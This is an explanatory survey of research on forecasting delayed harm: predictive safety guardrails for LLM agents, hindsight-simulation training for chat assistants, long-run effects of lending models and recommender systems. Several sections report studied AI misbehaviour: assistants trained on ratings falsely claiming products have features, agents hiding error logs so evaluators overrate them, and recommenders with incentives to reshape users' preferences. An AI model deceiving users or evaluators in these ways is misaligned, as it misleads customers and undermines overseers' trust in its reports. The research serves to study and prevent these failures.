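The guardrail model first writes a summary of the likely future and then judges whether the run is safe. Its training rewarded summaries both for matching what happened next and for leading to correct judgments. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely agents plan long computer tasks, the share of unsafe runs fell from 84.2% without a guardrail to 7.5% with the model. The average across three benchmarks was 7.2%, and it rose to 12.3% when the model judged without first writing a summary. It fell to 5.2% when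 the model was given a summary of what really happened next, which suggests that better forecasts would help a little more.

They help much less at the beginning of a task. When Xiong and colleagues gave the guardrail only the first quarter of each run, the average rose to 28.0%, and on LPS-Bench to 49.8%. Much of the guardrail's apparent foresight depends on evidence that appears late, when less time remains to change course. The training data is also a limitation, because language models simulated both the agents and the computer's responses, so the guardrail learned to predict generated text.

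### Does the forecast make the agent safer?

These results measure whole systems, in which a guardrail can improve safety for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, took the process apart in November 2026. They compared three settings:

- No prediction: the agent acts on its own judgment.
- Optional advice: the agent can ask a world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
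- Blocking: the world model checks proposed actions, and the agent must revise any that it predicts to be too risky.

The experiments used two simulated environments, one for digital office work and one for household chores. Seven language models served as predictors, and four of them also served as agents. The table shows how scores changed between no prediction and blocking. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column counts only chores that were both successful and confirmed safe.

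| Agent | Safety, digital | Completion, digital | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Blocking raised the digital safety score of all four agents, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But three agents completed less work, and only Gemini did better on household tasks. Optional advice raised the digital safety score for two agents and lowered it for the other two. Blocking also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) likewise identifies the computation needed per action as a weakness of looking ahead with language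 models.

#### Accuracy at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also gave the predictors recorded runs and had them predict whether a particular later action would break a rule. The predictions went as far as the sixth action in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first. Several models caught a smaller share of risky actions after the first action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones.

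Not every model declined, and Qwen-AgentWorld held up comparatively well. The task is also hard partly because the danger depends on what the agent does next, which would be uncertain even to a predictor with perfect knowledge of computers. Still, six actions take very little time compared with the weeks that may pass before an audit.

#### Safety gains without a useful explanation

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions by replacing the guardrail's explanations with unrelated text while keeping its original verdicts of risky or safe. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. So the explanations helped Qwen complete its tasks but seem to have contributed little to its safety. The verdicts may still have been valuable.

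When they also reversed the verdict, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed guardrail presumably stops most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A safety score alone can't show whether an agent has good foresight or just does very little.

Content mattered more for Gemini, whose safety and completion both fell when the text was unrelated or damaged. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the prediction with a real trial of the action in a separate copy of the environment, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, while Qwen's stayed at 84.7. Correct information about one action evidently helps some agents much more than others, and it doesn't prevent a violation several actions later.

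In one household run, a correct warning failed to prevent an unsafe action. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch that the agent could operate. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output still mentioned the live strip but predicted that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable, and it gave a risk score of 0.45. The agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

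#### Agents that don't use a good simulator

Poor forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also struggle with accurate ones. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions. The tasks were simple games, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 succeeded in 48% of tasks with access to the copy, which it used in 21% of them, and in 47% without access. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When they required agents to run a simulation before every action, average performance fell on all four kinds of task.

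In a second set of tests, which used questions about pictures, a generated simulation sometimes made a wrong answer more convincing. An agent that had settled on a guess would ask for a simulation of that guess and receive a plausible one. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

Most of these models are now old, and newer agents may use simulations better, but Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in more recent ones. When consulting the world model was optional, agents did so in 25% to 47% of digital runs. They changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%.

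### Naming a harm and forecasting it

Of the four conditions for a visible harm, a written description helps most with the state and the display. Suppose an agent moves a delivery from Friday to the following Tuesday. A video preview shows an entry moving across a calendar, while a sentence can add that the company promised the customer Friday, so any reviewer will understand the problem. However, the promise must be among the guardrail's inputs. If the agent read it twenty steps ago and the guardrail receives only the last seven steps, the state won't include the promise unless the plan mentions it.

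In the cases of the deleted logs, the Python version and the graphics driver, the damage is complete, or nearly so, when the agent acts, and is only discovered later. The guardrail needs information about what depends on what, but doesn't need to predict a long chain of events. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about such dependencies. This is probably why a system without long rollouts can give sensible warnings about damage that will surface in a month.

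Harm that depends on what other people do later is much harder to predict. A language model can easily write that cheap robotaxis may draw passengers away from buses, but that sentence contains none of the numbers that a city-level traffic model could estimate.

Even on a single computer, a warning can be too general to use. "This may make a later audit impossible" applies to almost any deletion, so an agent that always heeded it could delete almost nothing. With a written policy such as "keep access logs for two years", the agent can tell which files to keep, but then the person who wrote the policy has already foreseen much of the harm. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred's performance depends on how clear its policies are.

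Checking one action at a time also misses most diffuse harm. Suppose an agent copies 200 colleagues into a routine message, and each spends 30 seconds on it. The message takes up 100 minutes of other people's time, but no recipient suffers a harm that a policy would normally list. If a thousand agents each send one such message a week, every message can pass its check. A guardrail could estimate the total time lost if its inputs included the number of recipients and similar messages, and if someone had written a policy about wasted time.

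People could test whether warnings of delayed damage are real forecasts by recording them and checking what happens later. If a guardrail predicts that a computer's package manager will fail at the next update, an engineer can let the change go ahead on a spare machine and check it after the update. A few hundred such checks would show how often the warnings are correct, and checking a matching set of approved actions would show how often the guardrail misses damage. The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues measured only what happened before the task ended, so neither provides these rates.

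## Chat assistants trained on simulated outcomes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a way to take later consequences into account when judging a chat assistant's advice, without waiting for them to happen. A world model simulates what happens after the assistant gives advice, and evaluators see the result before they rate the advice. The evaluators do this only while developers are training the assistant, not each time a customer asks for help.

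### Judging by expectation and by outcome

Developers usually train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare an assistant's answers, and the developers then adjust the assistant to give more answers like the ones people rate highly.

People normally give these ratings right after the conversation, before the advice has had any effect. The ratings therefore depend partly on how well people expect the advice to work, and an assistant can raise them by making people too optimistic.

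In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K, a very high picture resolution. The assistant's product information lists television A at $1,860 and C at $1,438, both with 8K, and B at $1,010 with no resolution given. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said B had 8K, and the customer chose it. A customer who rates the service at this point is pleased, having apparently saved $428. With hindsight simulation, the customer gives a rating only after learning the simulated outcome of the purchase, so the rating drops if the television turns out not to have 8K. The assistant trained on these later ratings recommended C.

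The paper defines a separate value for each kind of judgment. Let $s$ be the actual situation, including B's resolution, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s, z)$ is the value the customer can expect from then on, given what someone in that state of mind would go on to do. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\left[U(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

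In the foresight value, $s$ comes from $b(z)$, the customer's beliefs as shaped by the conversation, whereas in the hindsight value it comes from $w$, the world model's beliefs. Both formulas include the customer's state of mind $z$ because the conversation still affects what the customer buys.

Suppose a television with 8K is worth +1 to the customer, one without it −1, and no purchase 0. After the false claim, the customer is 95% sure that B has 8K, so buying it has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives B only a 20% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Training on the hindsight value therefore discourages the false claim that training on the foresight value rewards.

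### Simulated customers and human ones

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customers in training, and no humans took part. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two smaller models that are old and weak by today's standards. The simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each assistant model.

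The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, such as the freshness of the pasta, and its description could confirm a feature, deny it or leave it out. The researchers measured the quality of the advice with a "true utility" based only on the price and whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

In the shop, training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings earned it very high satisfaction scores but made it very unhelpful. With PPO, a common training method, its average satisfaction score was 0.97, while its true utility was −0.71. Hindsight simulation raised the true utility to 0.18.

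Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later examined how immediate ratings cause this damage. When its information showed that a product lacked the requested feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't mention the feature, the rate of false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell which claims were true, but what it told customers depended much less on the truth.

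In the human study, half of the 200 participants used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no further information. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. The study counted a return as regret.

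| Measure | Immediate ratings | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Only the training used simulated outcomes. The participants learned whether the item in the fictional shop really had the feature. This makes the result more convincing, because an assistant trained on a model's guesses did better when people checked its advice against the facts. But the participants didn't spend their own money or use a television for a month.

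The first ratings are nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no sign that one assistant was much worse. The study had 200 participants but only ten shopping scenarios. The replies were prepared in advance, so everyone who asked the same assistant the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. The number of scenarios therefore matters more than the number of participants when comparing the two assistants. The hindsight-trained assistant did better consistently across the ten scenarios, which strengthens the comparison.

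### How much error the simulation can tolerate

Liang and colleagues argue that training on simulated outcomes can help even though the simulations can be wrong, because the errors don't depend on what the assistant says and so it gains nothing by trying to influence them. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The assistant's praise for television B then doesn't change how likely the simulated B is to lack 8K.

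Training on simulated outcomes can work even if the world model is somewhat inaccurate. If the true chance that B has 8K is 20% and the world model estimates 40%, buying B still has a hindsight value of −0.20, so training still discourages the false claim. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B served as its own world model. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model did, but the resulting assistant still reached a true utility of 0.12.

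If the world model puts the chance at 60%, the value becomes +0.20 and training favours selling B to everyone. The error is in the world model, and the assistant's words determine how many customers it affects. Although the assistant can't change any television's simulated resolution, it can steer customers towards whichever one the world model overrates.

Random errors can lead to a systematic bias when the option with the highest estimate is chosen. Suppose ten televisions are equally good, and the world model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The television with the highest estimate is then overrated by about 0.3 on average. This does no harm while all ten are equally good, but a slightly worse eleventh television can get the highest estimate if the model overrates it enough. So the argument rules out damage from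 the assistant talking its evaluators into a false forecast, but the ordinary risk of optimising against an imperfect model remains.

The argument also depends on how the real world behaves. In the paper's first version, Liang and colleagues assumed that the assistant's output doesn't change how the world responds to the customer's actions, and that people can accurately judge the rewards they have received so far. Both assumptions are reasonable for the purchase of one television, but less so for an assistant that advises a million shoppers, whose purchases can change prices and stock, or for advice that gradually changes what people want. The buyer of B may also repeat the false claim to friends. A simulation could include this only if it took the conversation into account, but then the assistant's words could influence the simulation's errors.

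### A harm that the simulation omits

Omissions are a separate problem, and the paper gives a small example. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the hindsight-trained assistant said that only A did, and the customer paid $180 more than necessary. The simulated outcome covered only the dishwasher the customer bought, so a customer judging by it would find that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain.

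Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which the evaluator sees all the outcome information. This should expose the missed bargain, but the information still covers only the buyer's own outcome.

In a variant of this example, the purchase harms a neighbour. Televisions X and Y both have 8K. X is cheaper, but it has a powerful subwoofer that keeps the neighbour awake. X is worth 0.8 to the buyer and Y 0.7. The neighbour loses 0.5 from X and nothing from Y, so the total for both people is 0.3 for X and 0.7 for Y. But the simulated outcome includes only the resolution and the price, so the evaluators compare 0.8 with 0.7.

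The paper's theoretical analysis assumes evaluators who tend to choose the better outcome but sometimes make mistakes. They prefer X with probability

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_X - U_Y)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how sensitive they are to differences. With $\beta = 10$, 73% of evaluators prefer the assistant that recommended X. If the simulation included the neighbour, and the evaluators cared as much about the neighbour as about the buyer, only 2% would. Hiring a hundred times as many evaluators would measure the 73% more precisely without bringing it any closer to 2%.

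A longer simulation doesn't help either. Liang and colleagues proved that when evaluators see $N$ steps of the outcome, the estimated difference between two assistants lies within

$$\frac{g^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - g}$$

of the true difference, where $g$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $g = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this margin shrinks from 18 with no simulated steps to 0.09 with 50. But the "true difference" counts only the buyer's rewards, so it leaves out the neighbour's lost sleep, just as the delivery robot's value estimate left out the wheelchair users' detours.

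Using several simulators would help if at least one included the neighbour. However, *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains assistants on simulated users, warns that simulators from different model families may share biases. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that simulated users are poorly suited to revealing risks absent from the models' training data, and that simulations can become unrealistic over long periods.

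Noisy neighbours surely appear in the training data, so a language model could mention them if a developer asked. Some simulations also have more room for them. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates 60 days of everyday life in a shared environment that changes as people act. A developer could add a neighbour to such an environment, but would still have to decide that the neighbour's sleep counts.

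### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Evaluators who are shown simulated outcomes don't have to predict them, but they can still misjudge an outcome if they see too little of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, so the evaluators rewarded it.

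Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general consequences of such mistakes. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$. The evaluators see only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video or a log, and form beliefs about which events could have produced it. Their ratings therefore reflect

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(s') \mid O(s)\,\right]$$

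where the average runs over the events $s'$ that they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Given enough ratings, ordinary training favours the system with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is the one whose results look best.

Suppose the system that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best one doesn't look best. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, Lang and colleagues proved that the best-looking system must then show at least one of two faults in comparison with the truly best one:

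- Deceptive inflation: evaluators overestimate its results more, and it looks better overall.
- Overjustification: evaluators underestimate its results less, but its true value is lower.

In the example of the first fault, an agent installs software and hides the error messages, and an evaluator who sees a clean log and isn't suspicious enough rewards this. In the example of the second, the agent prints a long, unwanted log to prove that it did the work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the result as an inequality in which the extra overestimation must be at least as large as the loss in true value.

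The dishwasher case resembles deceptive inflation in that the customer overrates the purchase because they don't see the cheaper machine. It also shows how simulated hindsight can replace a bad forecast with an incomplete observation.

Lang and colleagues showed that a developer's attempt to correct for what evaluators can't see can fail even if the developer knows exactly what the evaluators believe. Two sets of values lead to identical choices if, for every possible observation, their expected values under the evaluators' beliefs are the same or differ by the same constant. For example, one set might count only the buyer, while the other also counts the neighbour. If the evaluators assume after every simulated purchase that the neighbour slept well, both sets predict the same choices. No amount of feedback could then reveal whether, or how much, the evaluators care about neighbours.

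Lang and Forré offer a possible solution, so far only in theory. They describe an evaluator's belief about an outcome as a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that the rating is a weighted sum of those strengths. The weights can be recovered if the evaluators' beliefs, across everything they see, span all the combinations of features that can occur.

In the television example, each outcome is a pair of values, 1 for yes or 0 for no, for whether the set has 8K and whether it keeps the neighbour awake. If evaluators see only simulations of (1, 0) and (0, 0), the developer can learn only how much they value 8K. Adding (1, 1) also shows how much they mind the noise, because it differs from (1, 0) only in keeping the neighbour awake. Lang and Forré mention that developers could show evaluators simulations designed to find out their opinions on particular situations. A few scenes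 with a sleepless neighbour might therefore be enough to learn how much evaluators object. To use this for the next customer, the developer would still need to know how loud each television is and how thin the walls are.

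## Loan decisions and what later happens to borrowers

A bank that uses a model to decide on loans mostly needs to know whether applicants will repay. The later effects on applicants matter less to the bank, but a great deal to the applicants themselves. In the United States, a credit score sums up how reliably someone has paid their debts, and a default can lower it enough to prevent them from getting their next loan. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model can capture this delayed harm with one extra variable, the borrower's later credit score.

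### A single loan

Let $p$ be the probability that an applicant repays. A repaid loan changes the credit score by $c_+$ and a default changes it by $c_-$, which is negative, so the expected change is

$$c_+\,p + c_-\,(1 - p)$$

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set $c_+ = 75$ and $c_- = -150$, on a scale from 300 to 850. The borrower's expected change is therefore $225p - 150$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$.

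If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, its expected profit is proportional to $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$, where $p$ is the chance of repayment. It therefore breaks even at $p = 4/5$ and doesn't lend below that. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average. The bank turns away people with repayment chances between 67% and 80%, whom a loan would help on average, but it doesn't lend to anyone who would lose points on average.

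Suppose a new rule lowers the approval cutoff to $p = 0.6$. A borrower at that cutoff loses 15 points on average, since $0.6 \times 75 - 0.4 \times 150 = -15$. A preview that stops at approval makes the rule look generous, because more people get loans and none of them has a reason to complain yet. If the state includes the later score and the rollout runs until the loan is due, the preview can show a 60% chance of gaining 75 points and a 40% chance of losing 150.

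A lender could also check for this harm in its own records. Individual results at $p = 0.6$ have a standard deviation of about 110 points, so an average loss of 15 points can't be detected from a handful of cases. But about 420 such borrowers would be enough to detect it as reliably as in the ambulance example, where detecting a one-second delay took hundreds of thousands of trips.

### Approval rules for whole groups

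Liu and colleagues average the expected change over all members of a group, counting people without a loan as unchanged. The table shows this calculation for an invented group with five equally large classes of applicants. The last column gives the average for the whole group if the bank lends to the class in that row and every class above it.

| Chance of repayment | Expected change per borrower | Average change for the group |
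|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 80% | +30 | +16.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | +18 |
| 60% | −15 | +15 |
| 20% | −105 | −6 |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a group: improvement if its average score rises, stagnation if it stays the same and decline if it falls. They call it relative harm when a group does worse than it would under a bank that only maximises profit. Lending down to the 60% class is an improvement compared with no lending at all, but a relative harm compared with a bank that stops at 80%, where it just breaks even. The group gains 15 points, although a fifth of its members can expect to lose points.

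The paper examines two fairness rules proposed for protecting disadvantaged groups. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those who would repay. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Demographic parity does damage when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets a common approval rate close to the one it would choose for the larger group alone, and has to approve applicants far down its ranking of the smaller group to match it. A bank that only maximises profit never causes decline in this model, provided that a default is worse for the bank than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. The numbers above meet this condition, since the bank loses four times what it would have gained and the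 borrower loses only twice.

To see which outcomes were realistic, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with estimates of how often black and white borrowers at each score repaid. They assumed that repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. When a default cost the bank four times its gain from a repayment, demographic parity lowered the average score of the black group, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much as the bank gained from a repayment, none of the three rules lowered it. Without a fairness rule, such a bank lends only to people whose probability of repaying, $p$, is at least $10/11$. It therefore refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, so a rule that makes it lend more can do more good.

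The result is therefore not a general argument against fairness rules. The rules help in an even wider range of cases if the bank underestimates how reliable a disadvantaged group is. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, choosing the approval rate that raises the group's average score most, within a limit on the profit the bank gives up. In the table, that means lending down to the 70% class. This approach requires a trustworthy forecast of the score changes, and separate cutoffs for each group might not survive a legal challenge in the United States. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that lenders there leave race and gender out of their algorithms to comply with fair-lending law.

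### From one round to many

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending. They thought changes in the wider economy might matter more than the bank's policy over longer periods. But a borrower's first loan also affects whether they get a second, and this effect alone can reverse the conclusion drawn from one round.

Suppose that borrowers with $p = 0.6$ who repay their first loan reach a score at which 90% repay the next one, while those who default can't borrow again. The second loan brings the 60% who repaid another 52.5 points on average, so the expected change after two rounds is $-15 + 0.6 \times 52.5 = +16.5$. The loan looks harmful after one round and helpful after two, although 40% of these borrowers are still 150 points down. If the repayment chance had risen only to 65%, the two-round result would have been −17.25. A longer horizon gives a better answer only if the model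 correctly predicts how borrowers' prospects change after each loan.

Srinivasan's *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) describes how Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending problem to 100 rounds. A bank that followed the equal-opportunity rule sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than it did under a profit-maximising bank. But the disadvantaged group also received considerably more loans, so whether the rule helped or hurt the group depended on whether one measured credit scores or access to credit.

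The rule also failed by its own standard, because equalizing opportunity in each round didn't equalize it over the whole simulation. Suppose a bank approves 50% of reliable applicants from both groups in one year and 90% in the next. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no disparity. But a group with 300 reliable applicants in the first year and 100 in the second ends up with 60% approved overall, while a group with 100 and then 300 ends up with 80%.

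In other cases a long horizon hides an early harm. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) starts from US credit-score data and computes a lending policy meant to treat two groups equally in the long run. The two groups' chances of getting a loan and of repaying it ended up close, but they differed widely during the first 20 steps. Someone who needed a loan in that period would benefit little from the eventual equality.

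The choice of horizon matters even more if refusals discourage people from applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a lending simulator in which a group applies more often as it becomes wealthier and as more of its members get loans. The simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics drawn from a US income dataset, and the men start out richer. When the lender learned to follow the equal-opportunity rule, it soon approved men and women at nearly equal rates. But the men applied more, and over time they received four times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was 1,087 on the simulator's scale, only slightly smaller than the 1,181 left by a lender that pursued only profit. The share of women who received a loan during an episode of the simulation peaked at 5% to 7%, then fell to 1.8%.

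An audit of approval rates would miss this because it covers only people who still apply. When Palit and colleagues penalised the lender for the wealth gap itself, the gap shrank to 47 and the lender kept about two thirds of its maximum profit.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In Eutopia, the lender's decisions change the population it will later judge. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this general problem. A prediction is performative if people act on it and so change the data it was meant to describe. In the paper's example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk, and the high rate makes default more likely. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique.

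Banks usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest results. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the population changes when the model changes a little, $\beta$ how much the training gradient changes when the data change, and $\gamma$ how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. People must react weakly enough that each retraining changes the model less than the last. If the ratio reaches 1, retraining may never settle.

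Suppose that 10% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest rates enough to add half a point of real risk. If the model predicts 10%, then 15% default. After retraining it predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. If training minimises the squared error, the ratio in this example is 0.5, so each correction is half the previous one and the prediction approaches 20%. A prediction of 20% produces a 20% default rate, so further retraining changes nothing. The forecast is then accurate on average, but twice as many people default as would have at the lowest rate.

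A stable outcome isn't necessarily good, even for the bank's own accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the stable model is close to the most accurate one if people react only weakly to the model. But neither model accounts for how many borrowers default because of the rates they pay.

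Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the bank learns what happens to everyone, whereas a real bank learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which every applicant would repay, but the bank begins by lending only to a type that makes up 10% of them. Its data then contain only repayments by that type. Retraining on these data strengthens the preference, and the bank keeps refusing the other 90% without learning that they would repay. This happens even though nobody in the example reacts to the model.

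As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model on a worst-case estimate for refused applicants, within limits set by the outcomes of similar applicants who got loans. Over 400 rounds of simulated lending, a bank using this method did almost as well as one that could see every applicant's outcome. The limits depend on how much the chance of repayment differs between similar applicants. A bank can't learn this from approved applicants alone, but it could estimate it by approving a small number of applicants at random.

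### What a default costs the borrower

A model that includes what later happens to borrowers can still get it wrong. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a borrower loses twice as much by defaulting as they gain by repaying, so a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses on average. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a borrower's score rises whenever their chance of repaying is above 50%, so the same borrower gains. In Eutopia, borrowers who default end up as wealthy as they were before the loan, so no loan can hurt the borrower.

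That assumption affects Palit and colleagues' conclusions. They recommend penalising the wealth gap partly because almost everyone then gets at least one loan, while equal opportunity leaves 15% to 26% of each group with none. If defaults did lasting damage, some of those people might be better off without a loan. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for similar simulations, takes its lending rules from earlier studies, so any mistake in those studies would carry over.

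Experiments with real loans can test such assumptions. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues ran a randomised study of credit-builder loans, which people take out to improve their credit scores. On average, the loans had no effect on scores, but the results varied a good deal between borrowers, depending above all on whether they already had instalment loans. The new loan caused some borrowers to fall behind on existing debts. These results suggest that a fixed gain for repaying and a fixed loss for defaulting are too simple, though they don't give a value for $c_-$.

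Researchers can measure approvals much sooner. Hair, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs*, compared how different lenders treated the same applicants for business loans. Younger owners were more likely to get a loan if the lender considered recent cash flow in the business's bank account. This may well be an improvement, since many young owners haven't had time to build a credit score. But this result covers only the lending decision, and the extra loans could still turn out well or badly for the borrowers.

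### Family, neighbours and other lenders

Even a perfect forecast of a borrower's credit score would leave out harm to anyone else. A borrower who repays the bank with a sister's savings gains 75 points, the same as one who repays out of a pay rise. The sister's loss appears in neither the bank's records nor the borrower's score.

The model also leaves out other lenders, although the effect of a refusal depends on them. Liu and colleagues assume that a refused applicant's score stays the same on average. But suppose the applicant with a 60% chance of repaying the bank turns to a more expensive lender instead, and has only a 50% chance of repaying there. The expected change in score is then −37.5 points. The bank's loan would leave the borrower's expected score 22.5 points higher than that, though still 15 points lower than not borrowing at all. And if the bank's loan causes the borrower to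 miss payments to other lenders, as in the study by Burke and colleagues, those lenders bear part of the cost.

A loan can also change a neighbourhood, for instance by keeping a shop open or by leaving its owner too indebted to pay the staff. The simulation in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* places loan applicants in a social network and lets them opt out if they come to see the bank as unfair. Even weak connections between people may matter. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), a more general model of how groups advance, a very small advantage from network ties was enough to keep two groups apart in the long run. To forecast such effects in a real town, a bank would need to know who lends to whom, who works for whom and who has stopped applying, but its loan files contain very little of this information.

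## Recommender systems and changes in what users want

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos or products each user sees. It records what people saw and how they responded. Its developers have to infer what users want from these records because they can't look it up directly, as a lender can look up a borrower's credit score a year after making a loan. What the system shows can also change what users want. If a feed gradually makes someone despise their neighbours' politics, the harm is a change in that person's preferences, which the logs don't contain.

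### Why changing a user can pay

Many feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. A system can increase engagement by learning what users like, or by turning them into people who engage more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the second way with a user called Bob. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one costs the system 100 points. But it also turns him into someone who enjoys them, and each one after that earns 100 points. If leaving him alone earns nothing, the total after $H$ steps is

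$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2)$$

A system changes what Bob wants if it plans three steps ahead, but not if it plans only one. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for users who can change once and can't change back. If the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, then changing the user is worthwhile for a system that plans far enough ahead.

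A longer horizon helps a model detect delayed harm, but it can also give a planner a reason to cause that harm. Shortening the horizon isn't safe either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click favors it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

A system may also act as if it planned ahead when its developers intended it not to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change their own future data. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. They called the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the program doesn't act on it, and asked whether a different training method could reveal it.

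Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a game against its own previous move. Defecting added half a point in the current round, while cooperating added a whole point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many agents now cooperated, giving up reward now for more later, although the reward hadn't changed.

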